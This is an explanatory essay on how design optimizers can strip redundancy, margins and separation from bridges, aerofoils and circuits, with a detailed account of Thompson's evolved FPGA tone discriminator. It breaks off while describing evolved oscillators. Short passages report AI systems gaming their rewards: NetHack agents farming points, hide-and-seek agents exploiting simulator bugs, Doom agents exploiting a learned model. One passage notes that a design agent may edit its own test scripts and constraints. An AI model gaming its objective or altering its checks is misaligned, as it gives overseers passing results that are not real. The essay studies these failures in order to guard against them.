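# Do safety features survive when optimizers redesign physical systems?

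## What counts as a safety feature, and what does an optimizer see of it?

Lighter cross members usually connect the heavy steel girders that run the length of a highway bridge. They may carry very little in ordinary traffic, but if a girder cracks, they can pass its load to the girders on either side, and the bridge may stay up. Redundancy is capacity beyond what normal operation needs, which engineers keep so that the system still works after a part fails. The Federal Highway Administration's *Steel Bridge Design Handbook* (2015) gives the US design code's wording, that a redundant bridge can "perform its design function in a damaged state", and notes that a dictionary would list "superfluous" as a synonym. The extra capacity is superfluous as long as nothing breaks. The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River hung from chains of steel eyebars that had no backup, and it fell in 1967 after a single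 eyebar fractured.

Broadly, a safety feature is a part, margin or separation that helps only when something fails or conditions leave the normal range. An optimizer is any automatic procedure that changes a design to improve a score. Engineers use optimizers to shape aircraft parts, simplify circuits and arrange the blocks of a chip, and the score is usually something like weight, area, speed or power. The cross members in the bridge always add weight, but they improve the score only if the calculation includes a cracked girder.

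### How an optimizer works

An optimizer represents a design as data, then repeatedly varies the data, scores the result and keeps the better version. For a small truss of ten bars, the data could be ten numbers, one for the thickness of each bar. The program changes some of the numbers, calculates the new truss's weight and how far it bends under a given load, compares it with the previous truss, and repeats the process. The tested conditions are the loads, temperatures, inputs and faults included in the calculation. If they consist of one load on an intact truss, the program never calculates what happens when a bar breaks.

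The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) sets this loop beside the conventional one, in which engineers analyse a design, judge whether it is good enough and change it from intuition and experience. In the automated loop the judgement rests strictly on numbers, so engineers have to write the whole problem down beforehand, in a form such as this:

minimize f(x), subject to g_j(x) ≤ 0 for every j

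Here x is the list of design variables, the ten thicknesses. The function f is the objective, the quantity the optimizer tries to lower (or, with the sign reversed, to raise). Each g_j is a constraint, a condition the design must meet whatever the value of f. For example, "the truss must not bend more than 5 millimetres" becomes "deflection minus 5 is zero or less". A truss that bends 6 millimetres is rejected, however light it is.

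The textbook also advises designers to check whether a limit is justified when a variable ends up at it, since designers sometimes set limits that rule out a better score. This is sensible for most limits. But minimizing weight pushes thicknesses down, so a part will often end up at the minimum thickness set for safety, and a designer who follows the advice will keep questioning that minimum. If nobody recorded the reason for it, the next person may well relax it.

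The quantity that matters often takes too long to compute thousands of times, so engineers use a proxy metric, a measurement that is faster to compute, during the search. On a chip, total wiring length can be a proxy for the speed and power of the finished product. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results from machine learning, gives two other reasons for using proxies: the real goal may happen too rarely to guide a search, or it may be too hard to quantify. It also shows that a program can improve on a proxy without getting closer to the real goal. Many programs that researchers trained on the points score of the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points, making no progress toward finishing the game.

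An invariant is a property that must hold for every version of a design. It is a stronger requirement than a constraint, which applies only to one statement of a problem. If an engineer restates the problem with different variables and forgets the constraint, the next optimizer won't enforce it. An invariant must hold for the restated problem too.

### The optimizers

The four steps differ considerably between tools. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of designs, copies them with random changes, and forms the next generation from the best scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding, with a formula called the fitness function replacing the breeder's judgement. To evolve a walking robot, a researcher might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls. Because the method needs no theory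 of why a design works, the resulting designs can be hard to explain.

Topology optimization determines where to put material in a given space. The program divides the space into small cells, often many thousands, simulates the structure under the stated loads, and calculates how adding or removing material in each cell would affect the result. Then it adjusts all the cells together. A common version looks for the stiffest structure that a fixed volume of material can give. The method usually makes a long series of corrections to one shape, without a population of designs or random mutation.

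Logic synthesis turns a hardware description, which is text that resembles program code, into a network of logic gates. It also rewrites the network to make it smaller or faster, but the same inputs must still give the same outputs. Chip designers use it about as routinely as programmers use a compiler.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In macro placement, which means positioning large blocks such as memories on a chip, the program places one block at a time and receives a reward for the complete layout. The reward usually consists of proxy metrics, because a full evaluation of power, performance and area (PPA, the usual measures of a finished chip design) takes far longer. Training changes the program's rule for placing blocks, and engineers can apply that rule to the next chip.

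An AI agent that edits designs is a language model with access to the design files and the engineers' tools. It reads a report, changes the code, runs the simulation and reads the next report. A topology optimizer can only move material, but an agent may also edit the test scripts and the list of constraints along with the circuit, if its permissions allow.

### Four kinds of safety feature

It is useful to sort safety features by the conditions under which they help when asking whether they survive redesign. Most are forms of redundancy, margin, separation or a safe default state. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* includes all four. The Commission first proposed the criteria in 1967, and they are still in force, with amendments, as US regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition.

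Redundancy is the safety feature most engineers think of first. The nuclear criteria require a reactor's protection system to have enough redundancy that no single failure stops it from working. In electronics, triple modular redundancy (TMR) has a similar effect. Three copies of a circuit send their outputs to a majority vote, which overrules one faulty copy. For bridges, the eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions* list redundancy in the number of main members, in the behaviour of the bridge as a system, and inside a single member, where separate components keep a fracture from running all the way through. In all these cases, the benefit shows only if someone removes a part and scores what is left. Each specified failure of this kind is a damage case. A structure with a hundred members has a hundred damage cases if members fail one at a time, and more if two can fail together.

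Margin is the difference between what a system normally bears and what it can bear. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which by calculation can resist twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. According to Hansson, engineers use such factors to guard against heavier loads and poorer material than they foresaw, but also against imperfect theory, unknown failure mechanisms and human error. Engineers can test a design with heavier loads and weaker steel, but they cannot deliberately include a failure mechanism they don't know about, and a simulation cannot reveal errors in the theory it is based on. Tests therefore miss part of a margin's benefit, however thorough they are.

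Hansson would keep the lifeboats on an imaginary ship even if calculations showed that it was extremely unlikely to sink, because the calculations may be wrong. By those calculations, the lifeboats seem impossible to justify because they would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save.

Separation keeps one event from reaching several parts at once. The nuclear criteria require two physically independent circuits to supply power from the grid, and a protection system separate from the ordinary controls. They also count several failures from a single occurrence as one failure, so an applicant cannot treat a fire that burns through two cables as two unlikely accidents. When one fault disables several supposedly independent copies, engineers call it a common-mode failure. The benefit of separation shows only in events that can cause such a failure, such as a flood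 or the loss of a shared power supply. A test that disables the copies one at a time will show the benefit of redundancy but not of separation. When the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the criteria, it listed concurrent failures of redundant elements among the matters that still lacked suitable requirements, and the item remains on that list in the eCFR today.

A safe default state is the condition a system falls back to when it loses its power, signal or operator. One of Hansson's examples is the dead man's handle, which stops a train when the driver falls asleep. The nuclear criteria require a protection system to have such a state if it loses electricity or instrument air, or meets fire, steam or extreme cold. A tester has to cut the supply to see the benefit. If every test runs on a powered and connected system, the design scores the same with or without the fallback, apart from any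 penalty for including it.

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) uses a different classification, sorting 24 principles from the literature into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. A design optimizer cannot change procedures, such as operator training, because they are not in the drawing. Inherently safe design is harder to place. If an engineer picks a fireproof material over a flammable one, the optimizer has no separate part to delete, but it can still undo the choice by switching to a lighter material.

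### What can happen to a feature

The simplest outcome is removal, where the old design has the part and the new one does not. An engineer who knows what to look for can find this by comparing the two designs. Removal isn't always a mistake. Bridge owners deliberately accept steel members without backup, and pay for the tougher steel, stricter fabrication and closer inspection that the rules require to compensate. The Federal Highway Administration considers a new bridge of this type, if properly designed, as safe as any other.

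A safety feature can also stay in place but stop protecting. The Federal Highway Administration warns that when one of a bridge's parallel girders breaks, the others need enough capacity to carry the load it sheds. Otherwise they may fail in turn and the whole bridge may come down. If an optimizer thins each of four girders until it can just carry its own share, the bridge still has four girders but has lost that protection. Three copies of a circuit lose their protection in a similar way if a redesign makes them all draw on one power connection. Counting parts can also understate redundancy, since research has found some in bridges that engineers used to class as having none.

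Other designs meet their score in a way nobody intended, and they can do so without losing any safety feature. Dharna and colleagues classify these cases by where the flaw lies. In NetHack the flaw was in the score, so a better score would fix it. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek the score was reasonable, but the playing field had no edge, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever. The hide-and-seek researchers had to build a boundary, and they also added a penalty for leaving the field.

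It also matters whether someone left the rule out on purpose. Simulations of walking robots commonly end a trial when the robot's torso drops too low. In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, one team removed this rule to see what other movements would emerge, and the robot slid along on its hips with its feet hardly touching the ground. The result shows what the rule had been preventing, and it would be wrong to describe it as software evading a safeguard.

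### Unwritten rules

Human designers follow many unwritten rules. Dharna and colleagues write that people do this through common sense, physical intuition or familiarity with the task, while a program follows only the rules its makers have implemented. *Engineering Design Optimization* gives a simple example. If an optimizer is asked for the lightest structure with no lower limit on thickness, it returns a negative thickness, because the formula then gives a negative weight. An engineer might forget to set that limit, probably because no engineer would draw such a structure. Lehman and colleagues similarly report that researchers running evolutionary experiments often learn that they asked for something far from what they had in mind.

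The contrast between human designers and optimizers can be overstated. Hansson recounts that people believed the Titanic unsinkable and equipped it with lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Bridge designers used to count load paths without usually checking whether those paths could take the extra load. Engineers also normally review what an optimizer produces. *Engineering Design Optimization* tells them to examine the result and restate the problem, because a first attempt seldom yields a practical design. An engineer who sees a negative thickness will catch it at once, but a missing cross member is harder to notice because the simulated bridge carries its ordinary traffic without it.

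## Why would an optimizer remove something that keeps a system safe?

An optimizer has information only about how a part changes the score, not about what the part is for. It can therefore remove a part whose safety benefit isn't included in the score, or use up a safety margin that no constraint protects. It can also settle on a design that looks safe only because the simulation is wrong. All of this can happen even when the software is working correctly.

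### Parts whose benefit is not in the score

Suppose the girders of a bridge weigh 80 tonnes and the cross members 5, and the objective is to minimize weight while the intact bridge carries ordinary traffic. If the bridge passes the traffic test with or without the cross members, the 80-tonne version scores better. The same reasoning applies to any part that worsens the score by some amount c and makes no difference to the tests. Removing the part from any design gives one that passes the same tests and scores better by c, so no design with the part can be the best one, however small c is.

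If the calculation includes the possibility of a cracked girder, the value of the cross members depends on how likely a crack is and how much damage it would do. Suppose the cross members cost $200,000, a girder cracks with probability p during the bridge's life, and without cross members the crack would bring down the bridge at a cost of $50 million. On average the cross members save p × $50 million, which is more than they cost if p is above 0.4%. Leaving the crack out of the calculation is equivalent to setting p to zero.

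This argument applies to the best possible design, but real searches often stop before reaching it. A program that starts from an existing bridge and makes small changes may leave some cross members in place. If a part doesn't affect a design's score, the versions with and without it tie, and the program returns one of them by chance.

*Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) gives an example from wing design. Mark Drela, an aeronautical engineer at MIT, had used conventional methods to design an aerofoil, the cross-section of a wing, for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. He then used an optimizer to reduce its drag. With the lift fixed and no limits on the shape, the optimizer soon made the aerofoil very thin. A wing needs thickness for its spar, the beam inside that resists bending, but the program was calculating only drag. Drela had expected this, and he fixed the thickness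 at two points.

On a second aerofoil, designed for high-speed flight, Drela fixed the thickness at one point about a third of the way back. The program cut drag by 40%, but it made the rest of the region that holds a jet's main structure considerably thinner on average. Drela then limited the strain across the whole region instead. The program restored the thickness there but put a severe hollow in the underside just in front of it, which might have been impractical to build. A wing needs this thickness for ordinary strength on every flight, so it isn't a safety feature, but an optimizer would remove spare strength in the same way.

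### Margins that no constraint protects

An engineer who needs a plate 10.3 millimetres thick will probably order 12 millimetres, because that is a standard size. The extra thickness is a margin that nobody wrote down. An optimizer that minimizes weight will return 10.3. *Reliability-based design optimization using kriging surrogates and subset simulation* (Dubourg, Sudret and Bourinet, 2011) explains that cost and performance requirements conflict, so the best solutions often lie on the boundary of what the constraints allow. This makes these solutions rather sensitive to uncertainty in both the conditions and the model.

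For example, suppose the heaviest load on a beam over its lifetime follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. The beam fails if that load exceeds its capacity.

| Capacity | Standard deviations above the mean load | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 150 tonnes | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 140 tonnes | 4 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 130 tonnes | 3 | about 0.13% |
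| 120 tonnes | 2 | about 2.3% |
| 110 tonnes | 1 | about 16% |
| 100 tonnes | 0 | 50% |

If weight is proportional to capacity, cutting capacity from 150 tonnes to 120 saves a fifth of the material and makes failure about 80,000 times as likely. An engineer who writes the constraint as "capacity must be at least the mean load" will get a beam that holds exactly 100 tonnes and fails half the time. If the constraint requires 1.5 times the mean load, the optimizer will stop at 150. So the optimizer keeps a safety factor that is in the constraint and removes any margin beyond it.

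The problem is worse for a design that sits on several limits at once. If it has an even chance of breaking each of five limits, and the chances are independent, it will meet all five only about 3% of the time.

The figures at the top of the table are the least reliable, because nobody has enough data to know how often a load five standard deviations above the mean occurs. They are also correct only if the beam's capacity is known exactly. If capacity varies too, with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, the failure probability for a nominal capacity of 150 tonnes rises from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 5,000.

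Engineers can put the uncertainty into the problem itself. This is called reliability-based design optimization, and Moustapha and Sudret (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators*, state it in a form that comes down to this:

minimize cost(d), subject to P(design d fails) ≤ p

Here d is the design and p is the highest acceptable probability of failure. If p is 1 in 1,000, the lightest acceptable beam in the example has a capacity of about 131 tonnes. The optimizer still chooses a design at the limit of what the constraint allows, but a design at that limit is now safer.

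The difficulty is the computing time needed to estimate very small failure probabilities. Plain random sampling typically needs between a million and a hundred million samples for each design, according to *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016). More efficient methods need thousands, which is still too many when the search has to repeat the calculation for every candidate. In 2011 Dubourg and colleagues wrote that applications were still limited to academic examples.

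In *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026) worked with Airbus on two communications satellites that share a rocket. They maximized the time that one satellite can hold its position before it runs out of propellant, under constraints that included the launch mass and the time taken to reach orbit. They modelled 18 uncertain quantities, such as the efficiency of the thrusters. Designers usually add fixed safety margins to the limits, which shortens the lifetime somewhat. When the team instead limited the probability of breaking each constraint, the loss of lifetime was 66% smaller, and the satellites still met their constraints with high probability. It may therefore be right to remove a generous margin if a calculation of the risk replaces it.

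### Choosing the design with the most flattering error

A simulation only approximates the real thing, so an optimizer compares estimates. Suppose that 1,000 brackets can each actually carry 100 kilonewtons, and that the simulation makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 kilonewtons. The optimizer picks the bracket with the highest simulated strength, which will be about 116 kilonewtons. If the requirement is 110, that bracket passes in the simulation but is too weak in reality. This happens even if the simulation is right on average for every bracket, because the optimizer picks the one whose strength the simulation overestimates most.

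Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. If s is the standard deviation of the errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85s on average with three options and by 1.54s with ten. With 1,000 options, the average excess is about 3.2s, only about double the excess with ten. The highest of N estimates is below a given value only if all N are, so if each has probability F of being below it, the probability for the highest is F^N.

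Ben-Haim proves the general case by comparing the winner with the truly best design. The winner's estimate is at least as high, and its true value is no higher. So the winner's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as the best design's error, which averages zero.

The curse weakens when some options really are better than others, though less than first reported. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give new figures for three options. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first reported. When they are three standard deviations apart, the excess is only 0.07. Errors that all the estimates share also weaken the curse. For example, a simulation that overstates every bracket's strength by 10% doesn't change their ranking.

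It probably matters more for safety that simulations are less accurate for some designs than for others. Suppose 500 of the brackets have familiar shapes and typical errors of 5 kilonewtons, and the other 500 have unusual shapes and typical errors of 10. The best familiar bracket will score about 115 and the best unusual one about 130, so the winner will almost always be one of the unusual brackets, for which the simulation is less accurate.

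Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *WingBench*, where optimizers and AI agents designed wings for flight near the speed of sound. A learned model predicted a wing's performance in about a second, while a detailed airflow simulation took about 30 processor-hours. The team had trained the model only on wings for which the simulation had worked, and it often predicted strong scores for wings on which the simulation failed. Of 6,629 requests for a detailed simulation, 4,009 returned no score. These failures show that a search can move far into regions where the model's predictions can't be trusted. They don't show that the wings were physically impossible, since the simulation software may have been unable to handle their shapes.

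This can happen even when a model fits past data well. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) contains a constructed example in which the fitted model is accurate on the data, but the option that looks best lies where data are sparse, and none of its predicted gain is real. Ordinary linear regression can behave similarly when it has many variables.

The winner's curse also affects a program that improves one design step by step. Suppose that removing a part makes a design worse by an amount e, and that the measurement has random errors with a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which deals with language models that revise their own systems, gives the average error as 1.53e when the program accepts such a change. An accepted change therefore looks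 like a gain of about 0.5e on average, although it makes the design worse by e.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating a high estimate with some scepticism and combining it with what one expected beforehand. An engineer who expected brackets like these to vary around 100 kilonewtons by about 5 would lower the winner's estimate from 116 to 108, halving its lead over the expected 100, and reject the bracket. Ben-Haim asks where the engineer would get these prior probabilities, a reasonable objection for a new type of design.

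### Aerofoils optimized for one flight condition

Even without random error, a score can mislead if it covers too few conditions. Drela's drag calculations were accurate enough for his purposes, but with the thickness of the Daedalus aerofoil fixed, he minimized its drag at only one value of lift. The drag there fell by 13%. When he checked other values, he found that the improvement held only very close to the one he had chosen. Elsewhere the new aerofoil was worse than the one he had designed by hand.

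The program had raised a small bump on the surface. On a slow aircraft, the air flowing over the wing tends to separate from the surface and reattach further back, leaving a pocket of stagnant air that causes drag. The bump filled this pocket, but the pocket moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air broke away at the bump and formed an even bigger pocket. The objective did not include stalling, and at higher lift the friction rose rapidly and the wing soon stalled, losing lift because the air no longer followed its surface.

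Drela tried again with two values of lift and got two bumps, but the result was still worse in practice than his original. With six values he got six bumps, smaller penalties between them, and a slight improvement over part of the range. He compared the optimizer's behaviour to "almost devious cleverness", but concluded that it had correctly solved a badly formulated problem.

Drela also found that giving the program more freedom made the result worse in practice. As he increased the number of shape variables from 5 to 40, the drag at the chosen lift kept falling, but the range over which the aerofoil was any better shrank almost to nothing. He concluded that the number of tested conditions should grow in proportion to the number of design variables, though each added condition requires more computation at every step. He suggested keeping the variables to a minimum, but admitted that it is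 hard to know how many are enough and that too few may rule out a good design.

### Exploiting errors in a simulator

A simulator can also be accurate in most situations but badly wrong in a few rare ones. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 triggers a bug that gives it an excellent score. An engineer who tries 50 designs will almost certainly miss the bug. A program that tries a million at random will almost certainly find it, and will keep the candidate because of its score.

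Dharna and colleagues collected several cases of this kind. In simulated hide-and-seek, after the researchers added a boundary to the playing field, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let players push themselves forward even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which made the ramps pass through the wall.

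Errors in a learned simulator are harder to find because no programmer wrote the faulty rule. The AI researchers Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. The program found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, and others that could make a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither is possible in the real game. The researchers explained that such strategies usually fail there because they rely on the network's errors in situations unlike its training data.

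These games involved no safety features, but an engineering simulation can have similar gaps. If a structural simulation leaves out buckling, the sudden sideways bending of a thin column under load, it will overestimate the strength of slender columns, and a search for light structures will favour them. The resulting structure will have a smaller safety margin than the engineers' calculations show.

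### Highly optimized tolerance

Some researchers have argued that optimization makes systems fragile even when the score accounts for failures. The best-known version of this argument is highly optimized tolerance, a theory from 1999. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* explains it with a model of a forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on a square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

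If the trees stand at random, planting more helps only up to a point. Beyond a certain density, most of them form one connected mass, and a single spark can destroy it. Carlson and Doyle then let a program add trees one at a time, each where it would most raise the expected yield, given the chance of a spark on each square. The program left lines of empty squares that acted as firebreaks, and the yield rose above 0.9. It left those squares empty, though each could have held a tree, because its score accounted for fires.

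The firebreaks closely matched the expected sparks, dividing the forest into small patches of trees where sparks were likely and large ones where they were rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer later solved a continuous version of the model exactly in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002). In two dimensions, the best patch area is proportional to the spark probability raised to the power −2/3, so a place with a thousandth of the sparks gets patches a hundred times as large. If the forester knows exactly where the next spark will land, the best forest has an empty square there and needs no firebreaks.

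Such a forest does badly when conditions differ from the forecast. If sparks land evenly across the grid, large fires become more likely than small ones, because the largest patches are now as exposed as the rest. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. Neither change has much effect on a random forest, although its yield is much lower to begin with.

Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in power grids, living organisms and the internet, which copes well with the loss of a router but is extremely sensitive to bugs in its software. They also stress that the forest is not a realistic model of any particular system. The forest model proves that optimization can produce this kind of fragility, but not that it did so in the power grid.

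Newman and colleagues objected to maximizing the average yield because it leads to occasional enormous fires, even if the forecast is right and the firebreaks are perfect. An average gives no extra weight to disasters. They replaced the yield with a measure that penalizes large losses more than proportionally. In its stronger versions, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion to risk, and the largest fires disappeared. They suspected that the new forests would also be less vulnerable to gaps in the firebreaks and changes in the sparks, since the biggest patches were smaller, but they did not test this. They also warned that the yield might fall further in other models.

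Carlson and Doyle had already noted that designers can protect against further hazards by accepting less than the maximum yield, as engineers often do. So the two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. In both sides' models, an optimizer builds protection if the objective rewards it, but builds little wherever the objective gives it little weight.

### The formulation as the cause

Results from engineering support this. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) compares two computed structures that use similar amounts of material. The one designed without a limit on the probability of failure failed in 1.58% of simulated cases. With a limit, the program put more bars inside the structure, which then failed in 0.12% of cases. Drela's results also improved when he optimized his high-speed aerofoil at four speeds instead of one. The new design was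 an attractive improvement on the original over most of the range. An early study, *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils*, reports that minimizing drag at one speed, with a single added limit on drag at another, avoided the usual penalty at lower speeds.

Errors in a simulator need a different correction, because adding conditions to a faulty simulation does not remove the fault. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents design robots, and people build and film every design that passes its task in simulation. Assembling, repairing and testing the 135 robots they built took an estimated 240 hours. When a robot passes in simulation but fails in reality, the agent may make a small change to its copy of the simulator. The researchers accept the change only if the simulated robot then fails as the real one did. A redesigned robot must also pass in at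 least three of five simulations with slightly different physical conditions before anyone builds it. Building and testing this many designs is practical for small robots but not for bridges.

The fault therefore seems to lie in how the problem is formulated, not in optimization itself. An optimizer keeps a protective part if the calculation includes the failure that the part guards against and gives that failure enough weight. The people who formulate the problem have to think of these failures in advance, but in Drela's experience, nobody can know the right objective and constraints at the outset without a long record of closely related problems.

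The choice of optimizer still matters. Drela's incomplete objective did limited harm with 5 shape variables, but with 40 it produced an aerofoil that performed well at almost nothing except the test. A company that switches to more powerful design software but keeps the same tests and requirements may therefore end up with less safe designs.

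## What did circuits evolved on real hardware exploit?

In the 1990s, a few research groups evolved electronic circuits by loading each candidate onto a physical chip and measuring its output. This left no simulator errors to exploit, but the winning circuits often relied on properties of one particular chip or of the laboratory around it, and worked less well or not at all when those changed.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

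*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known example, which Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose users set its circuit by loading configuration bits. His model, the XC6216, has a 64 by 64 grid of small cells, each of which can compute a simple logic function and pass signals to its four neighbours. Thompson let the search use a 10 by 10 corner, which takes 1,800 bits to describe, so there were about 10^542 possible configurations.

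The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both were square waves, voltages that jump between low and high, and the output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, a regular pulse that lets a circuit count time. Thompson provided no clock and no timing components outside the chip, and many people thought the task impossible. A cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

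The search started from 50 random configurations. To score one, a computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was:

|k₁ × (total output during the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total output during the 10 kHz bursts)|

The score is highest when the output is always high for one tone and always low for the other. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't matter which is which, and the best circuit swapped the two partway through the run. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%. Thompson needed them because, without them, a circuit that passed its input straight to its output got a small score through a quirk of the measurement, and the search got stuck on such circuits. He had also tried a score that checked only whether the output was above or below the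 threshold between 0 and 1, but it failed, and he concluded that a score has to reward very small improvements.

Each generation kept the best circuit unchanged and filled the other 49 places with mutated offspring, which averaged 2.7 mutations each. The best circuit in the first generation held its output at 5 volts. After 220 generations the best one was more or less copying its input, and after 2,550 it produced waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100. He stopped at about generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

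To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that held the output of one random cell at a time at 0 or 1. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it kept holding that cell and tried another. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without making the circuit worse. A few of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of these in the top-left corner constant caused only unwanted pulses or a slight delay, but doing the same to another near the bottom right severely degraded the circuit. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

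During evolution the chip's temperature had varied over a range of about 10 °C, centred on 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then tested it outside this range. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, similar errors appeared during the 1 kHz tone. The circuit tolerated moderate temperature changes because, at its usual temperature, its output switched from low to high between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz, well away from both tones. Heating or cooling shifted this frequency range, and errors began when it reached one of the tones.

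Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip, where the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. If the errors fall equally on both tones, a 7% loss means that the output is at the wrong voltage about 3.5% of the time. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit got worse, although another member worked perfectly there. The search quickly adapted the circuits to whichever region he was testing them in.

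### How the circuit measured time

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later spent months analysing the circuit. They called its operation "bizarre", according to Gordon and Bentley's survey *Evolving Hardware*. They found that the output changes only when the input falls from high to low, and that it depends on how long the input has just been high. The input stays high for 500 microseconds with the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds with the 10 kHz tone. The circuit settles on the right output within 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ends.

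The circuit was inactive for the whole pulse, yet its output afterwards depended on how long the pulse had lasted. The circuit has several feedback loops, paths by which a gate's output returns to its own input, and such a loop could in principle keep time by oscillating. But an OR gate outputs 1 whenever either input is 1, so a high input forced a series of these gates into fixed states, which broke most of the loops within 20 nanoseconds. The one remaining loop was inactive too. Power consumption fell to its idle level, and a detector that Thompson and Layzell built for very short pulses found none.

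They simulated the circuit and also built it from separate small chips, but neither version could distinguish the tones. They then went back through the evolutionary record to the first ancestor that had responded to frequency. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its logic diagram was identical to its immediate predecessor's, which had shown no such response. The mutations had only changed details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell didn't use. Such changes would make no difference in a purely logical simulation.

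Thompson and Layzell guessed, but could not confirm, that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, so that the loops started up from a slightly different state afterwards. They understood how the rest of the circuit turned this small difference into a steady output, and could reproduce that part in simulation. The unconnected cells all lay on or right next to the path that carried the most delicate timing signals. Changing the delays on that path in a simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells, so the cells probably fine-tuned those delays.

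Some circuits with feedback run normally for a long time and then suddenly and permanently change their behaviour. Thompson scored each candidate for only five seconds, which would almost never reveal such a fault. But the analysis showed that every high pulse resets the whole circuit to the same fixed state, so he and Layzell judged such a fault highly unlikely. They did not need to know how the circuit measured time to reach that judgement.

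### Design rules lifted on purpose

Popular accounts usually describe the circuit as more fragile than it was. Thompson reported a severe effect from disabling only one of five unconnected cells, but a common version says that disabling any of them destroys the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. The circuit also performed worse in another part of the chip and on other chips of the same type, but it did not stop working altogether. Thompson scored the circuit by a difference in average voltage and did not count right and wrong answers, but Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* gives it a success rate of more than 50% by generation 1,400.

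A more important omission is that Thompson deliberately lifted the usual rules of digital design. A logic gate's transistors act as powerful amplifiers, and its output takes a moment to settle at 0 or 1. Designers therefore allow feedback only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every gate has settled before its output affects its own input. Gordon and Bentley explain that if a design follows such rules and stays within the specified conditions, the manufacturer guarantees that the chip will behave as the logic diagram predicts. The same design then works on any chip of that type.

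The waiting time between clock ticks is a safety margin, like the extra steel in a bridge. If a gate slows down because the chip is warm, it can still settle before the next tick. Thompson did without this margin to see what a search could do with the chip's full physical behaviour. He thought the resulting circuit probably used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same job, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

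The optimizer in this experiment therefore did not delete a safety feature. Its search began with random configurations, which had no protective parts, and Thompson had not given it the design rules as constraints. Similarly, the simulated walking robot slid along on its hips after researchers removed the rule about falling. The experiment does show what the rules of digital design protect against. Without them, a circuit that appeared perfect on an oscilloscope depended on the temperature and on its position on the chip.

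### Oscillators and an accidental radio

Layzell went on to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a steadily repeating signal. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe the results. He wanted a frequency of 25 kHz from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing, and built a board of programmable switches that could connect the transistors in any combination. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was:

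a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the amplitude, the size of the output's voltage swing, and f is the frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken within about 2 milliseconds. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 measured frequencies, and k is a constant. The first term rewards any large output, including noise, and the second rewards a steady frequency close to the target.

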